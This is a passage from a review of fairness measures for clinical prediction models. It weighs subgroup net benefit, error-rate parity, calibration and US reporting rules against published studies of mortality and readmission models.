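When there are enough scans, the hospitals can use whatever works best for each group without taking scans from another, because overall subgroup net benefit is the average of the groups' values weighted by their size. With a cap on scans, giving more to one group leaves fewer for the others. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues compared ways of dividing the scans in which neither the overall benefit nor that of the most deprived fifth could rise without the other falling. With scans for 3% of people, the choice of division changed the overall benefit by at most 0.8 per 10,000, but changed the benefit for the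 most deprived fifth by up to 4.2 per 10,000. Favouring deprived areas would therefore reduce the overall benefit very little.

These results depend on the threshold and on *λ*, and on the assumption that the data record outcomes equally well in every group.

### When fairer predictions may not bring fairer outcomes

Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, argue that net benefit is still too simple because it combines benefits and harms linearly and cannot represent risk aversion. They built a full decision tree for UTICalc, a calculator that estimates whether a young child with a fever has a urinary tract infection. It recommends taking a urine sample with a catheter when the risk is 2% or more. Its developers later removed race as a predictor and added the duration of the fever and any earlier infections.

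The change significantly reduced the gap in sensitivity between Black children and others. It added a recommendation for a catheter for 27 of the 112 Black children and removed it for seven. Among the 180 other children, it added the recommendation for eight and removed it for 35. Yet the average expected utility, which Anderson and colleagues based on the costs of tests, treatment and complications, hardly changed, going from 0.9504 to 0.9499. They conclude that fairer predictions did not produce fairer outcomes.

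That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. The gap in expected utility between the two groups fell by more than half, from 0.0151 to 0.0068. Anderson and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.44 for this change, which is inconsistent with the standard deviation of 0.0027 they report across repeated resampling. That standard deviation would put the change of 0.0083 about three standard errors from zero. The study still shows that a large change in who gets a catheter can have little effect on average utility.

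### Sixty-three measures

In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) searched the literature and found 63 fairness measures in 42 papers. Only 19 were designed for health care, 33 require a decision threshold, and only one, subgroup net benefit, was based on clinical utility. The table gives their verdicts on the main measures, and "parity" in it means equal values across groups.

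| Measure | Verdict | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC parity | Recommended | Only alongside a comparison of calibration |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended | Needs a clear clinical rationale |
| Conditional statistical parity | Recommended | Compares flagging rates among patients alike in a legitimate factor, such as other illnesses |
| Statistical parity | Use with caution | Assumes that risk does not differ between groups |
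| Calibration measures | Use with caution | Need a calibration plot for each group |
| Equal opportunity with predictive equality | Use with caution | Depend on a threshold that is often arbitrary |
| Predictive parity with its counterpart for unflagged patients | Use with caution | Same reason |
| Equalized odds | Inadvisable | Unclear how to combine the two error rates |
| AUPRC parity | Inadvisable | Favours groups with higher event rates |
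| Accuracy and F1 parity | Inadvisable | Improper, and tied to one threshold |
| Cross-group AUROC | Inadvisable for now | Too little testing in health care |

The condition attached to AUROC parity is essential because lowering every predicted risk in group B leaves the AUROC within that group unchanged. In *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) found lower AUROCs in intensive care groups with higher death rates, and case mix may partly explain this.

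The worked cohort supports the verdict against F1. F1 is 0.24 in A and 0.30 in B, so by this measure the model is better for B, even though it misses a larger share of the deaths in B. Matos and colleagues call the use of the Matthews correlation coefficient for this purpose questionable. It is 0.31 in A and 0.30 in B, which is almost no difference. One of their reasons against AUPRC is that it is only semi-proper, but so is the AUROC, which they recommend. AUPRC's dependence on event rates is a better reason, since its baseline is 0.02 in A and 0.04 in B.

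Matos and colleagues disagree with Hardt and colleagues about equalized odds less than the word "inadvisable" suggests. They object to merging two error rates into one figure, but accept reporting the rates side by side. The merged figure is ambiguous because it can be either the larger difference between groups or the average difference. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment*, a 2026 study, set a tolerance of 0.10 for differences in error rates between groups. In the worked cohort, the differences are 0.20 for missed deaths and zero for false alarms. The larger difference exceeds the tolerance, but the average does not.

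Most of the 63 measures also rely on the recorded outcome being unbiased. Matos and colleagues describe an American model, analysed by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, that used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less, and the model underestimated their needs. Comparing flagging rates between groups might have revealed this, but comparing errors could not, because the outcome was biased. The choice between the two kinds of measure therefore depends partly on how far the hospitals trust their outcome data. Data on death within 30 days are fairly safe from this bias, while a readmission happens only if the patient can get to a hospital.

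These verdicts are qualitative judgements, and Matos and colleagues call for testing them with simulations and real data. They also question whether equality should be the goal. A gap between AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different consequences from a gap between 0.70 and 0.60. They would prefer to set a minimum acceptable performance for every group.

### A preset band in cancer care

A hospital has to decide how much inequality it will tolerate, ideally before it sees the results. Ganta, Kia and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, did this for a model that predicts death within 180 days. The Mount Sinai hospitals in New York planned to use it to prompt doctors to talk with patients about their goals for care near the end of life. The clinical leaders agreed in advance that a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 for any two racial groups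 would count as no evidence of bias. The upper limit is 1/0.80, so the order of the groups does not matter. Ganta and colleagues also tried a stricter band of 0.90 to 1.11.

The model was tested on 43,274 patients, 11.1% of whom died. Its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every group compared. The table shows the other results for the three named groups.

| | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
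| Patients | 4,112 | 8,180 | 22,580 |
| Death rate | 9% | 15% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 72% | 70% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 32% | 28% |
| PPV | 19% | 28% | 21% |

Across all six pairs of groups, including patients of other or unknown race, the ratios ranged from 0.96 to 1.02 for sensitivity, 0.87 to 1.16 for the false-positive rate and 0.86 to 1.17 for the share flagged. All fell within the agreed band. Some comparisons involving Black patients fell outside the stricter band because the model flagged Black patients more often, including those who survived.

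Ganta and colleagues prioritized equal opportunity over equalized odds because a false alarm leads to a conversation, which is unlikely to do harm, while a missed patient may die without having had one. They did see a longer-term risk in unequal false-positive rates, since doctors may start to ignore flags for one group if those flags are wrong more often.

The fairness tests did not include PPV, which would have failed. The ratio of PPVs is 0.75 between white and Black patients and 0.68 between Asian and Black patients. This conflict follows from the identity, because PPVs have to differ when error rates are nearly equal but death rates are 10% and 15%. The difference also matters for the concern about ignored flags, since doctors see how many flagged patients die, not the false-positive rate. By that measure, flags were more reliable for Black patients than for the other two groups.

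The reported confidence intervals look too narrow. The ratio of sensitivities between Asian and white patients is 0.99, with a reported interval of 0.97 to 1.01. But only 373 Asian patients died, and the counts give an interval of about 0.92 to 1.06, which is still well inside the band. The study excluded the 42 Native American patients from the comparison because there were too few. It did not compare calibration between groups, although the researchers had balanced the classes before training, which inflates predicted risks.

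A band for ratios can also be more lenient than it looks. Sensitivities of 95% and 80% have a ratio of 0.84 and would pass, even though the model would miss 5% of deaths in the first group and 20% in the second. In the worked cohort, the sensitivity ratio is 0.75, which is outside the band. But group B had only 40 deaths, so the 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 0.98, and the hospitals could not rule out a true ratio inside the band.

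## The argument for reporting fairness measures beside AUROC

An overall AUROC of 0.92 gives no hint that the model in the worked cohort misses two in five deaths in group B. Because of cases like this, many researchers want fairness measures published beside every AUROC. The argument has four premises:

1. A good overall score can conceal unequal errors between groups.
2. Unequal errors can cause unequal harm.
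3. AUROC and calibration for each group do not reveal all of these errors.
4. People who see fairness measures make better choices about models.

### Unequal errors in a surgical registry

The worked cohort shows that the first premise can be true, and so do some real models. Lucas, Schootman and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Prediction Models to Identify Patients With Colorectal Cancer*, fitted a logistic regression and three machine-learning models to American surgical registry data on 112,077 patients to predict readmission within 30 days of surgery. In all four models, the AUROC, the false-positive rate and the share of readmissions missed differed significantly between racial groups.

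The clearest gap was for patients of "other" race, who made up 5.6% of the total. Three of the four models missed a larger share of readmissions in this group than among Black patients, and this group consistently had the lowest false-positive rate. It was also the only group for which the models failed the four-fifths rule, which compares the shares of patients flagged in each group.

All three results would follow if the models gave these patients lower risks, and those lower risks may have been correct. Ahmed (2026) points out in *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* that the study compared error rates but not calibration. Hospitals may also have wrongly recorded some patients' race as "other", so it is unclear which patients the finding describes. Another 18% of patients had no recorded race.

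The study therefore supports the first premise but not the third. The AUROC also differed between groups, so a table of AUROCs by race would already have prompted questions.

### When an error becomes a harm

A missed event harms a patient only if flagging the patient would have led to effective care. Suppose extra care prevents a fifth of the deaths among flagged patients. In the worked cohort, flagging would then save 4.8 lives per 1,000 patients in group B, compared with 6.4 if sensitivity were 80%, as it is in group A. The lower sensitivity would therefore result in 1.6 more deaths per 1,000 patients in group B, but no more deaths if the extra care had no effect.

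Few studies measure such harm. *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of bias in models based on health records and found that none of the models was in use in real health care.

The best-known evidence from a model in use is the 2019 analysis by Obermeyer and colleagues, in which Black patients had lower risk scores than equally sick white patients. A programme that offers help to the patients with the highest scores would miss some Black patients who need it as much as the white patients it selects. This is good support for the second premise, although the error came from the choice of outcome for the model to predict.

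### What AUROC and calibration leave out

The following example proves the third premise. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients each have 100 events, and every predicted risk is correct. In the first group, 500 patients have a risk of 1% and the other 500 have a risk of 19%. In the second, 100 patients have a risk of 55% and the other 900 have a risk of 5%.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
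| Event rate | 10% | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| O:E ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Events flagged at a 10% threshold | 95 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Non-events flagged at a 10% threshold | 405 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The AUROC, calibration and net benefit are identical in both groups, but the model misses nine times as many events in the second. Whether this is unfair is debatable. The 45 missed patients had a risk of only 5%, and finding them would mean flagging 855 others, or 19 false alarms for each event. At a 10% threshold, the hospital accepts only nine false alarms per event. A better predictor might separate the 45 from the rest, so the gap is a reason to look for one.

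The premise is true of summary figures, but not of a plot that Van Calster and colleagues recommend, which shows predicted probabilities for patients with and without the event. This plot would immediately show the difference in sensitivity if it were drawn separately for each group.

In *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, a 2025 study for the health-data network OHDSI, Markus looked for such gaps in Dutch primary care records. The two tasks were to predict readmission within 30 days for 44,938 patients and dementia within five years for 30,985. For readmission, a logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.616 for men and 0.626 for women, but its sensitivity and false-positive rate were both lower for women. For dementia, the AUROCs were 0.849 for men and 0.838 for women, and both rates were higher for women. Markus concludes that discrimination and calibration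 alone are not enough to assess differences between groups.

However, the study compared calibration only indirectly, through the Brier score, which also depends on discrimination and the event rate. Markus sees no clear difference between the sexes, but the scores for readmission were 0.105 for men and 0.086 for women. Predicting the average readmission rate for each sex (12.2% for men and 9.8% for women) would have scored 0.107 and 0.088, so nearly all of the difference comes from those rates. By this measure, the model hardly improves on a constant prediction for either sex.

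Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) did compare calibration in a much larger study, *Emerging algorithmic bias*, which used 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They trained random forests on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The table gives the differences between women and men in the 2013 test data, with 95% confidence intervals. The last three rows are in percentage points.

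| Women minus men | Death | Readmission | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.02 (−0.22 to 0.12) | −0.02 (−0.06 to 0.02) | −0.05 (−0.14 to 0.04) |
| O:E ratio | −0.34 (−0.67 to 0.09) | −0.08 (−0.20 to 0.05) | −0.01 (−0.28 to 0.26) |
| Sensitivity | 8.6 (−22.5 to 21.5) | −13.8 (−22.2 to −7.3) | −17.9 (−34.4 to −1.4) |
| Specificity | 12.5 (11.2 to 13.8) | 11.4 (9.7 to 13.1) | 9.3 (8.1 to 10.5) |
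| Accuracy | 12.5 (11.2 to 13.7) | 9.6 (8.0 to 11.3) | 9.0 (7.8 to 10.2) |

For readmission and pneumonia, the models missed a larger share of events in women than in men, although neither the AUROC nor the O:E ratio differed significantly. Accuracy was higher for women in every model. The similar AUROCs and O:E ratios are limited evidence of equal performance, because women had only 7.6% of the operations in 2013. The data are consistent with an AUROC for pneumonia that is 0.14 lower for women than for men.

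### Gaps that event rates explain

Critics object that a gap in error rates at a single threshold may reflect only different event rates. When one group has fewer events, accurate predictions for that group are lower on average, so fewer of its patients reach the threshold, whether or not they go on to have the event. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that some gaps are expected for this reason.

The effect can be large. With the readmission rates Markus reports and a threshold of 11%, a model that is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.62 in both sexes would have a sensitivity of 69% in men and 47% in women, assuming normally distributed scores. Its false-positive rates would be 52% in men and 30% in women.

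By the same calculation, differences in event rates explain most of the gaps among the veterans. The published rates imply that about 9.5% of men and 6.7% of women returned to hospital within 30 days. At the study's threshold of 8.8%, a perfectly calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.76 in both sexes would have a sensitivity of 72% in men and 58% in women. This 14-point gap matches the one Davis and colleagues observed. For pneumonia, event rates would explain about 16 points of the 18-point gap.

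In the worked cohort, by contrast, event rates explain none of the 20-point gap, which disappears when the hospitals recalibrate the model for each group.

A hospital can tell these cases apart if researchers report each group's event rate and calibration with its error rates. The hospital can then compare the observed gap in error rates with the gap that correct risks would produce. This would help with the Dutch dementia model. Women developed dementia slightly less often than men (2.1% against 2.5%), which should have lowered the model's sensitivity and false-positive rate for women, but both were higher than for men. The model may have overestimated women's risk relative to men's, and a calibration plot for each sex would show whether it did.

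The gaps also depend on the choice of threshold. Davis and colleagues used the thresholds that maximized the average of sensitivity and specificity, so the gaps they report do not correspond to any decision a surgeon has to make. Markus plots the gaps over a range of thresholds, so a hospital can look up the gaps at its own threshold.

### When the recorded outcome is wrong

The event-rate explanation depends on correct records. Suppose 10% of patients in each of two groups develop a complication that needs hospital care. Everyone affected in the first group returns to hospital, but only six in ten of those affected in the second group do, because the others live too far away or cannot afford it. The recorded readmission rates are then 10% and 6%.

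A model that fit these records perfectly would underestimate the second group's need for care by 40%. It would still be well calibrated against recorded readmissions in both groups, and its lower sensitivity in the second group would look like a harmless result of a lower event rate.

The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied had this kind of flaw, because it predicted costs instead of illness. Ahmed stresses that the bias came from this choice, not from the learning method. Obermeyer and colleagues needed a separate measure of how sick the patients were to detect the bias. A hospital could check a readmission model similarly by taking patients with the same predicted risk and comparing deaths at home, or later blood test results, between groups.

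In *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, Wang, Weiner and colleagues (2024) applied fairness measures to three common readmission models, using 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida. They concluded that the measures are useful as a routine check but "insufficient to inform mechanisms or policy changes". This objection therefore limits what a hospital can infer from fairness measures, but it does not make the AUROC a better guide, because the AUROC is calculated from the same faulty records.

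### Reporting a gap and forcing it to zero

Another objection is that parity can worsen care for one group without helping another. In the worked cohort, achieving equalized odds at B's current rates would mean ignoring correct flags in group A. Training a model under parity constraints has similar problems. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* that such constraints often fail to improve the model for any group and can worsen calibration for all of them. Khosla, Ganiyani and colleagues (2025) applied fairness constraints to a model for patients who had lung cancer surgery in *Development and fairness assessment of machine learning models for predicting 30-day readmission*. This improved the balance between groups, but some disparities remained.

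Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, show how an adjustment can improve one measure and worsen another. They fitted a random forest to predict readmission among patients with diabetes in 130 American hospitals, then fitted a second version that included indicators for missing data and weighted patients to correct the racial mix of the training data. They also trained both versions on artificial Medicare claims. The table compares the versions at a threshold of 50%.

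| | Diabetes, original | Diabetes, adjusted | Medicare, original | Medicare, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.648 | 0.640 | 0.798 | 0.796 |
| Brier score | 0.231 | 0.213 | 0.187 | 0.183 |
| Difference in share flagged between racial groups, in percentage points | 20.6 | 12.4 | 69.3 | 73.0 |
| Lowest sensitivity in any racial group divided by the highest | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.63 |

In the diabetes data, the adjustment brought the shares of patients flagged closer together, but sensitivity became more unequal and the AUROC fell slightly. The adjustment would have looked like a success or a failure depending on which of the two fairness measures was reported. The apparent decline in the ratio of sensitivities could be due to chance, because the estimates are imprecise (95% confidence intervals of 0.22 to 0.69 before the adjustment and 0.10 to 0.55 after it). In the Medicare data,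 the adjustment improved neither fairness measure.

In the test data, 11.2% of the diabetes patients returned to hospital, so predicting 11.2% for everyone would have given a Brier score of 0.099, less than half of either model's score. Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An nevertheless describe the lower Brier score as an improvement in the accuracy of the probabilities. Both models probably scored so badly because they were trained on balanced classes, which inflates predicted risks. In the adjusted version, the calibration slope ranged from 1.48 to 3.90 across racial groups, when it should be 1. The inflated risks are a more basic fault than any of the trade-offs in the table, and correcting them would change how many patients in each group reach the threshold.

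These results support reporting several measures rather than enforcing parity on one. Publishing a gap lets a hospital ask about its cause without changing the model, while forcing the gap to zero changes who receives care, possibly for the worse.

A minimum standard for every group, which Matos and colleagues prefer to equality, avoids levelling down. With a minimum sensitivity of 70%, group A would pass at 80% and group B would fail at 60%, and making the model worse for A would not help B pass. But even a perfectly calibrated model can fall short of a minimum sensitivity in a low-risk group, as the example of the female veterans shows.

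A minimum standard for calibration does not penalize low-risk groups in this way. The model in the worked cohort would fail it in group B, because about 8% of the group's patients with a predicted risk of 5% die. Hospitals could also require the model to have a higher net benefit in every group than treating everyone or nobody. The model would meet that requirement in both groups, so the requirement alone would not protect B.

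Developers who are given a minimum to meet still need a way to reach it. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues tested training methods designed to help the group with the worst results, on tasks that included predicting death in hospital and readmission. In one database of 212,140 patients, a standard model for death in hospital had an AUROC of 0.85 for women and 0.78 for men. With few exceptions, none of the alternatives did better than standard training for every group. One exception was sampling equally from each racial group during training, which reduced the calibration error for Black patients from 0.65 to 0.30 percentage points. They concluded that improving results for a group may require more data or less noisy data.

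### Many groups and false alarms

The more comparisons researchers make, the more gaps they will find by chance. Davis and colleagues report nine measures for three outcomes, comparing women with men and Black patients with white patients. That makes 54 confidence intervals, of which two or three should exclude zero even if the models perform equally well for everyone. Sixteen clearly do, so chance cannot explain the overall pattern, although any single gap could still be due to chance.

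Measures that compare the best and worst groups are especially prone to this problem. Suppose five groups each have 30 events and a true sensitivity of 60%. On average, the lowest observed sensitivity will be about 50% and the highest about 70%. Their ratio is about 0.7, which would fail the four-fifths rule even though the true sensitivities are equal.

Researchers can reduce false alarms by choosing the groups and measures before they see the results. They can also use a stricter significance level, as Davis and colleagues did when they tested for changes over time at 0.01 instead of 0.05. A false alarm does little harm if it leads a hospital to collect another year of data, but if it automatically changes the threshold for one group, patients may get worse care because of random variation. This is another reason to keep reporting separate from enforcement.

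Researchers cannot find a gap between racial groups when the records do not identify patients' race. Ahmed notes that the 2023 release of the National Inpatient Sample, a major American database of hospital stays, no longer includes race.

### Gaps that change after adoption

A single report can go out of date. Davis and colleagues followed their models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, while women's share of operations rose from 7.6% to 11.5% and the readmission rate fell from 9.3% to 7.3%. In a second version of the analysis, an automatic system recalibrated each model whenever its overall calibration worsened, which happened six times for readmission, four times for pneumonia and twice for death.

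The gaps between groups did not always follow overall performance. In the original pneumonia model, accuracy and specificity fell for both Black and white patients, but more for Black patients. Recalibration improved both measures in both groups without closing the gap. The same model's calibration gap between men and women narrowed over the years, but only because calibration worsened for men while staying stable for women. Recalibration then helped men more than women, and the gap returned. Men had about 91% of the operations, so a system that monitors all patients together mainly responds to errors among men.

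The evidence of growing unfairness is mixed, because much of it concerns accuracy and specificity. Accuracy depends heavily on the event rate, and both measures depend on the threshold. Calibration gaps between Black and white patients were generally stable. The study still shows why a hospital should repeat the comparison and look at each group's results as well as the gap, which can narrow because one group's results got worse.

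### Reporting guidelines and the American rule

Under the TRIPOD+AI guideline, researchers should report performance for key patient groups and describe any steps they took to make the model fairer. The guideline does not prescribe a fairness measure or a maximum gap. The PROBAST+AI tool helps people reviewing published studies judge whether a study's participants, predictors, outcome and analysis make its results trustworthy. "Bias" here means a flaw in the study, as Ahmed explains for the earlier version, PROBAST. A study can therefore have a low risk of bias even if it reports a model with large gaps between groups.

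Neither tool has legal force, but the United States has a rule that does, issued by ONC (2024), the federal office that sets standards for certified health record software. More than 96% of hospitals use that software, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*. The rule was meant to let clinicians assess algorithms for fairness and validity, among other things.

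According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), since January 2025 the rule has required developers of certified software with a predictive tool to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. This information, often called a model card, includes the intended patients, the training data, how developers validated the tool, how well it performs and its known risks. Developers must also manage the tool's risks, but the rule sets no limit on how unequal the results may be.

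That duty is about to end. In October 2026 the same office published a final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), to reduce the burden on software developers. According to Nonalgorithmic, it removes the model card and risk-management requirements from 28 December 2026. The final rule removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, down from 34 in the original proposal, ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. The office argues that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. But many predictive tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review, so only the discrimination rule will still cover them.

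### Does reporting change decisions?

The fourth premise has the least support in these studies. Fairness measures can give someone a reason to choose a different model. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, by Khor and colleagues, compared models with and without race and ethnicity as a predictor. The Hospitalist, a medical news magazine, reports that the study included 4,230 patients and that the model without race and ethnicity had a false-negative rate of 12% for Hispanic patients and 3% for non-Hispanic white patients. Including race and ethnicity improved the false-negative rates, PPV and calibration across groups. A hospital that had removed race to be fair would have good reason to reconsider. But calibration by group also favored including race and ethnicity, so the problem could have been found without the error rates.

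Fairness measures can also help when two models have nearly the same AUROC. Markus found that a machine-learning method and logistic regression differed by less than 0.01 in AUROC, but the machine-learning models had more similar false-positive rates for men and women in both tasks. Training a separate model for each sex did not improve performance and widened the gaps in error rates.

These examples show how a careful reader could use the figures, but not whether hospitals use them that way, because none of the studies compared hospitals that received fairness measures with hospitals that did not. For the Mount Sinai cancer model, clinical leaders set an acceptable band before testing, which gave the results a role in the decision, but the study did not test whether the hospitals would have decided differently without the band.

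Some evidence suggests that researchers often don't compare patient groups when nobody requires it. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* examined earlier validation studies of four common readmission models. These had tested the models in different hospital systems and countries, but none had compared how well the models performed for Black and white patients. In the review by Chen, Wang and colleagues, eight of the 20 studies of bias used only general measures such as AUROC and sensitivity, and only one used a fairness measure based on calibration.

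The dispute over the American rule is partly about who reads the figures. When the office proposed ending the requirement, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith. But a table of subgroup results may help a committee decide whether to buy a model even if a doctor on a night shift has no use for it. The fact that clinicians seldom opened the cards is therefore weak evidence about how the cards affect purchasing. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed ending the requirement, and some of them argued that the results could be useful to buyers. From 28 December, hospitals that want the same information will have to ask for it in their contracts.
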